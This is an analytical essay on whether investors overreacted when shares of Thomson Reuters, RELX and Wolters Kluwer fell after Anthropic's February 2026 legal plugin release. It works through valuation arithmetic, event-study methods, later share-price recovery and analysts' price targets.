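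The analysts who wrote Morningstar's note own no shares in the three companies. But Morningstar itself sells financial data and research, and its shares fell 9% that day, according to Reuters' *Claude Cowork AI Agent Deepens Software Sector Selloff* (2026). It therefore had a stake in whether investors were being too harsh on information companies.

### What the falls imply about the legal businesses

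Morningstar's figures for the legal business's share of profit, 45% at Thomson Reuters and 10% to 13% at the other two companies, allow a rough test of whether the market overreacted. If each division's share of a company's value equals its share of profit, and investors marked down only the legal business, then Thomson Reuters' 16% loss in value means its legal business lost about 36%. That is a severe markdown for a business with a new competitor, but a possible one.

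The same assumptions cannot hold for RELX, because its shares fell 14% and its legal business accounts for at most 13% of the company's value. Investors would have had to value LexisNexis at less than zero. Wolters Kluwer's shares fell 13%, which equals its legal business's entire share of the company's value at the top of Morningstar's range.

Debt explains some of the difference, because lenders are paid first and shareholders bear the losses. If a company's businesses are worth £100 and it owes £20, its shares are worth £80. A 14% fall in the shares then reduces the value of the businesses by only £11.20. But if the legal business is worth £12 of the £100, it still has to lose 93% of its value to account for the fall.

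Investors may also have valued legal profits more highly than other profits. If they paid twice as much per pound of legal profit, law would make up about 21% of RELX's value, and the fall would imply that the legal business had lost about two-thirds of its value.

The most likely explanation is that investors marked down the rest of RELX too. If they cut the legal business by 36%, as the test implies for Thomson Reuters, that would explain about four percentage points of the fall in RELX's share price, since law is 12% of the total. An 11% cut to everything else would explain the other ten. Reuters reported that the financial data company FactSet fell 10.5%, and that Experian, which sells credit data, was among several London companies that fell between 6% and 12%. RELX's largest division sells risk analytics, so an 11% cut would have been in line with the falls at similar companies.

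Whether RELX's fall was an overreaction then depends mostly on whether the news justified cutting the value of its other businesses by a tenth. The news concerned more than law, since Anthropic released plugins for finance and biology research on the same day, and RELX owns the scientific publisher Elsevier. But those plugins were also instructions for a general assistant and did not include a rival to RELX's databases. Chartis, a research firm that covers risk technology, calls the market's view "too indiscriminate" in *Stay focused, build moats*. It lists LexisNexis Risk Solutions, part of RELX's risk division, among the data businesses that are difficult to replicate.

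The wider fall in software shares had also begun before the plugins came out. According to Chartis, the software and services companies in the S&P 500 lost about $830 billion in value between 28 January, two days before the release, and 4 February.

### Why a small change in growth can cause a large fall

Most of a share's value comes from earnings that are many years away, so investors can reasonably pay less for a company whose current profits are unchanged. A standard formula gives the price of a share whose earnings grow at a steady rate forever:

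price = earnings / (r − g)

Earnings here are next year's, which the formula assumes the company pays out to shareholders. The required return, r, is what investors want to earn each year for taking the risk. Lasting growth, g, is the rate at which they expect earnings to keep growing.

If the discount rate is 8% and investors expect earnings to grow 5% a year indefinitely, each $1 of next year's earnings is worth $33.33, which is $1 divided by the 3% difference. If investors lower their growth forecast to 4.5%, the difference becomes 3.5% and the same $1 is worth $28.57. The price falls by 14%, as much as RELX's shares did, without any fall in next year's earnings.

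A change this small would take a long time to show up in a publisher's accounts. After ten years, earnings growing at 4.5% a year would be only about 5% lower than earnings growing at 5%. The strong sales growth in 2026 is therefore almost no evidence against this explanation of the fall.

It is better evidence against a sharper but temporary slowdown. If growth dropped to 2% for five years and then returned to 5%, the formula implies a fall of about 12%. A slowdown of that size should appear in the publishers' results within a few years, and there is no sign of it so far.

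The effect depends heavily on the growth rate investors start from. With g at 3% instead of 5%, a half-point cut lowers the price by only 9%. Assuming 5% growth forever is generous, because few companies can outgrow the economy indefinitely. Even so, the formula weakens the argument that a 14% fall must be irrational because the plugin took away no current sales.

If law accounted for Thomson Reuters' whole fall, the value of its legal business would have dropped by 36%. Under the formula, that corresponds to investors lowering their estimate of its lasting growth from 5% to about 3.3%. That would be a large revision, but someone who expected Claude to take over much of contract review and drafting could defend it. Law can't account for RELX's whole fall, because its legal business would have to be worth less than nothing, which is impossible under the formula for a profitable business with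 any positive growth rate.

### How much investors learned from the plugin

Investors were already worried about growth before the sell-off. According to Reuters, Morgan Stanley's analysts wrote that most investors they had recently spoken with were "overwhelmingly bearish" on Thomson Reuters and doubted that it could keep up its growth in law against specialised AI tools. They were as worried about companies such as Harvey as about Anthropic.

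A fall caused by the plugin should reflect only what the plugin added to these worries. For example, if strong competition from AI companies would halve a publisher's value, and investors had put the chance of that at 20%, the threat would already have lowered the share price by 10%. To justify a further fall of 14%, investors would have to raise their estimate to about 45%.

That is a big revision after the release of a product with little new technology. Anthropic had presented the plugins as a relatively minor update, according to Fortune (2026). Ryan O'Leary, who covers legal technology at the research company IDC, told Global Legal Post that the sell-off was "reactionary". He saw no "unique and disruptive" advance in the product, and blamed AI hype and investors who did not fully understand legal technology.

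Mike Archibald, a portfolio manager at AGF Investments in Toronto, told Reuters that Anthropic had entered the business where Thomson Reuters makes much of its money, and that "sometimes the market just shoots first and asks questions later". His remark describes investors selling before they had worked out what the plugin did, but leaves open whether they would have sold less had they looked into it first.

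Artificial Lawyer called the selling irrational, noting that LegalZoom's shares fell too, even though its business is very different from the three publishers'. To the site, this looked more like investors dumping a whole sector than following a careful strategy. However, LegalZoom sells simple legal documents to people and small businesses, so a general assistant that can draft documents is arguably a greater threat to it than to Westlaw, and LegalZoom's shares did fall further. Investors were making some distinctions, though the small gap between Thomson Reuters' fall and those of the other two publishers suggests that they made too few.

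The plugin also showed investors that Anthropic was willing to sell directly to legal teams, which was probably more important than anything the software could do. In February, Artificial Lawyer wondered whether Anthropic might "stop where they are". Investors who had treated the first plugin as the start of a larger move into legal products were proved right in May, when Anthropic made a much bigger legal release. They could not have known this in February, but they could reasonably have thought it likely.

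Some defenders of software companies argue against a more extreme prediction than was needed to justify the fall in share prices. Immerman and Rodriguez (2026) write in *Good news* that the idea of AI killing the business model of specialised software "simply makes no sense". Both work for Andreessen Horowitz, a venture capital firm that invests in software companies. They may be right that the business model will survive, but slower growth, or a modest chance of something worse, would be enough to justify a fall of 14% or 16%.

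### Bustamante's objection about timing

In *10 Years Building Vertical Software*, Bustamante, the founder of Doctrine, argues that the market was right about the direction but wrong about the timing. He bases this on his view that investors were removing a premium rather than forecasting a collapse in sales. They had paid high multiples of revenue for companies whose advantages seemed permanent, and stopped when those advantages began to look temporary.

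He suggests judging how exposed a company is by asking whether its data is proprietary, whether regulation ties customers to it, and whether its software handles the customer's transactions. One yes means medium risk. The legal publishers can answer yes to the first, at least for their commentary, but regulation does not require a lawyer to use Westlaw, and a research database does not process payments, so by his test they are at medium risk. He associates share price falls of 20% to 30% with companies that have both protected and exposed businesses, where investors are unsure which matters more to the price.

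Bustamante expects long contracts to protect two years of revenue, but those two years contribute little to share prices. If the required return is 8% and earnings grow 5% a year, the first two years of earnings make up only about 5% of the price, and earnings more than ten years away make up about 75%. Peterson (2026), in *Is the business of frontier AI companies selling tokens?*, found much the same proportion when he modelled the values of OpenAI and Anthropic with a higher required return.

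If long-term growth drops from 5% to 4.5% immediately, the share price should fall by 14.3%. If the slowdown begins two years later, the price should still fall by 13.5% today, so investors who misjudged the timing by two years would have mispriced the shares only very slightly. Contracts help a publisher by protecting its income while it looks for a response to Claude, but they are a weak argument that its shares fell too far.

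In the formula, Bustamante's example of a 60% fall with flat revenue corresponds to cutting lasting growth from 5% to 0.5%. A much smaller cut would be enough to explain the falls of 3 February, even for Thomson Reuters.

### What event studies can measure

Economists use event studies to separate the effect of news from the general movement of the market. They estimate how much a share would normally have moved that day, given the movement of a benchmark, and attribute the rest to the news. The result depends on the benchmark. The S&P 500 fell 0.84% on 3 February, and Thomson Reuters fell about 15 percentage points more. Software and services companies in the index fell nearly 4%, according to Chartis, and Thomson Reuters fell about 12 points more than they did.

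The closest published study, *AI Agents in Financial Markets* (2026), covers different companies. It examines 31 American-listed companies around 24 February, after Anthropic had promoted Claude's ability to modernise old business software. Shares in eight companies that sell services for such software, including IBM and Accenture, fell by an average of 6.4% over three days, relative to a group of other software companies. Shares in sixteen banks, insurers and payment companies, which mostly use old software rather than service it, also fell, by 2.6%. Investors evidently distinguished between companies that might lose sales and those that might save money.

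These results depended heavily on the length of the period measured. Over 24 and 25 February alone, the service companies fell by 0.9%. Most of the three-day loss came on 23 February, when the story was already in the news. The same problem arises with the legal publishers. Thomson Reuters fell 16% on 3 February, but Artificial Lawyer reported that the shares were down 22% from five days earlier. A researcher who attributed the whole fall since the plugin's release to the plugin would include losses that began before most investors were paying attention to it, and perhaps for other reasons.

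Markets have reacted late to other AI releases too. After the Chinese company DeepSeek released its R1 model on 20 January 2025, share prices moved mainly between 24 and 27 January, according to *The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1* (2026). The paper also notes that companies were reporting results at the time, which makes it harder to isolate the model's effect. Companies were reporting in February 2026 as well. Thomson Reuters published its results on 5 February, and a day later shares in several industries fell again after Anthropic released a new model, Claude Opus 4.6.

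A larger sample helps with some of these problems. *The Cross-Section of Stock Returns and AI Exposure* (2026) uses 29 releases by leading AI companies, so unrelated news on any one day matters less. But it dates DeepSeek's release to 20 January, when the model came out, although the market didn't react until the following week. A study of the legal plugin that measured returns only on the day of the plugin's release would miss the fall completely.

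Even a perfect event study would show only how much of the fall the news caused, not how much was justified. To find out whether investors tend to overreact to AI products, researchers would need to look at many similar releases and check whether the affected shares usually recovered. The three publishers' shares fell on the same day for the same reason, so they count as roughly one case.

### Share prices since February

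RELX's shares have more than recovered from the fall, and those of Thomson Reuters have roughly recovered.

| Company | Fall on 3 February | Latest date | Change from just before the fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thomson Reuters | 16% | 11 November | about 4% higher |
| RELX | 14% | 2 December | 20% higher |
| Wolters Kluwer | 13% | 6 May | about 12% lower |

RELX paid an average of 3,095 pence for the shares it bought back on 2 December, according to its *Transaction in Own Shares*. The price had been 2,585 pence before the fall and 2,214 pence after it. RELX spent £2.25 billion on 87.9 million of its own shares during 2026, according to EconoTimes' *RELX Completes 2026 Buyback After Repurchasing 87.9 Million Shares* (2026). That is about 2,560 pence each, or about 17% less than the early December price. But the shares are still more than 20% below their February 2025 peak, so investors have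 not returned to their earlier view of the company.

The change in Thomson Reuters' share price depends heavily on the starting date. BNN Bloomberg's *Thomson Reuters unveils US$500 million share buyback plan* (2026) reported on 11 November that the Toronto shares were down about 15% for the year. They had already lost about 18% in 2026 before trading began on 3 February, so an investor who bought just before that day's fall had a small gain by November. The S&P 500, which ended 2025 at roughly 6,850, had risen about 13% by 4 November.

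Thomson Reuters also paid cash to its shareholders and consolidated its shares in 2026, which complicates the comparison. An investor with 100 shares worth $100 each has $10,000. If the company pays the investor $200 and replaces the 100 shares with 98, the investor still has $10,000 as long as the price stays at $100. The share price therefore needs no adjustment if the consolidation matches the payment. But a data service that adjusts only for the consolidation will raise the earlier prices and make the shares appear to have done worse. BNN Bloomberg does not explain how it calculated its 15%, and an error of two or three points would matter when the gain is only 4%.

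The estimate for Wolters Kluwer comes from Killacky's *The Claude Crash and Its Lasting Impact* (2026), which uses starting prices he estimated himself. He attributes RELX's better performance to the range of its businesses, and thinks investors came to agree that selling its shares had been irrational. But Wolters Kluwer also earns only about a tenth of its profit from law, and its shares had barely recovered by May, so low exposure to legal publishing can't fully explain RELX's recovery.

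Some of the recovery followed new information. In late February, Thomson Reuters gained 11% and RELX 5.5% after Anthropic presented Thomson Reuters as a customer and LexisNexis added the legal plugin to its own product, the Law Gazette reported. Investors had feared Anthropic as a competitor and now saw it working with the publishers, so this rise is weak evidence that the earlier, lower price was wrong.

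The later swings in Thomson Reuters' share price are harder to explain by news about its business. The American-listed shares traded as low as $76.28 during the year and opened at $112.57 on 6 November, according to Ryder (2026), in *Thomson Reuters (NASDAQ:TRI) Rating Lowered to Sell at Wall Street Zen*. Analysts expected earnings of $4.33 a share for 2026. With a required return of 8%, the formula implies that investors expected lasting growth of 2.3% a year at the low price and 4.2% at the November price. Sales in the company's legal division grew by 9% or 10% in every quarter of the year. Either investors learned a great deal from other sources, or the shares were too cheap at the low point or too expensive in November.

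In autumn, the shares also made large one-day moves without any news about lawyers leaving Westlaw. They rose 5.2% to $123.60 on 22 October (24/7 Wall St., *Thomson Reuters (TRI) Surges 5.2% After Hours, Adding $2.8 Billion*, 2026). During trading on 3 November they were down 8.3% after the company's results (Wallace, *Thomson Reuters (NASDAQ:TRI) Shares Down 8.3% After Earnings Miss*, 2026). The next day they rose 6.4%, and 24/7 Wall St.'s *Thomson Reuters Surges 6.4% in a Single Session to $118.78* (2026) found no confirmed reason.

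By November, investors' main concern had changed. According to BNN Bloomberg, some blamed the fall after the results on higher AI spending, which they feared would reduce profit. The same fear also hurt software companies, Alphabet and Amazon. The November price therefore reflects worries about costs as well as competition from Claude, so it can't show who was right in February about competition alone.

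### Analysts' later ratings

Most analysts who follow Thomson Reuters and RELX still think the shares are worth more than their market price. Ryder counts 11 buy ratings and six hold ratings for Thomson Reuters, with an average target price of $128.96, about 15% above the price on 6 November. The investment bank Jefferies began covering the company in October with a buy rating and a target of $130. But Scotiabank lowered its target from $138 to $135 in August, and the ratings service Wall Street Zen cut its rating from hold to sell in November.

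These ratings modestly support the view that the market overreacted. Analysts at banks and brokers recommend buying far more often than selling, and they set most of these targets months after the sell-off, when they had more information. Price targets are also forecasts, and the analysts who published high targets before the sell-off did not foresee it.

UBS raised its price target for RELX from 3,600 pence in September to 3,780 pence in November (*UBS stuft Relx auf 'Buy'*, 2026). Bernstein raised its target from 3,450 pence in October to 3,760 pence in November (*BERNSTEIN RESEARCH stuft Relx auf 'Outperform'*, 2026). JPMorgan's target was much higher, at 5,070 pence (*JPMORGAN stuft Relx auf 'Overweight'*, 2026).

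All three recommend the shares, but JPMorgan's target is 35% higher than Bernstein's. With r at 8%, the formula produces a gap of about that size if one analyst expects lasting growth of 4% and another expects 5%. The gap between the targets is also more than twice as large as the fall on 3 February.
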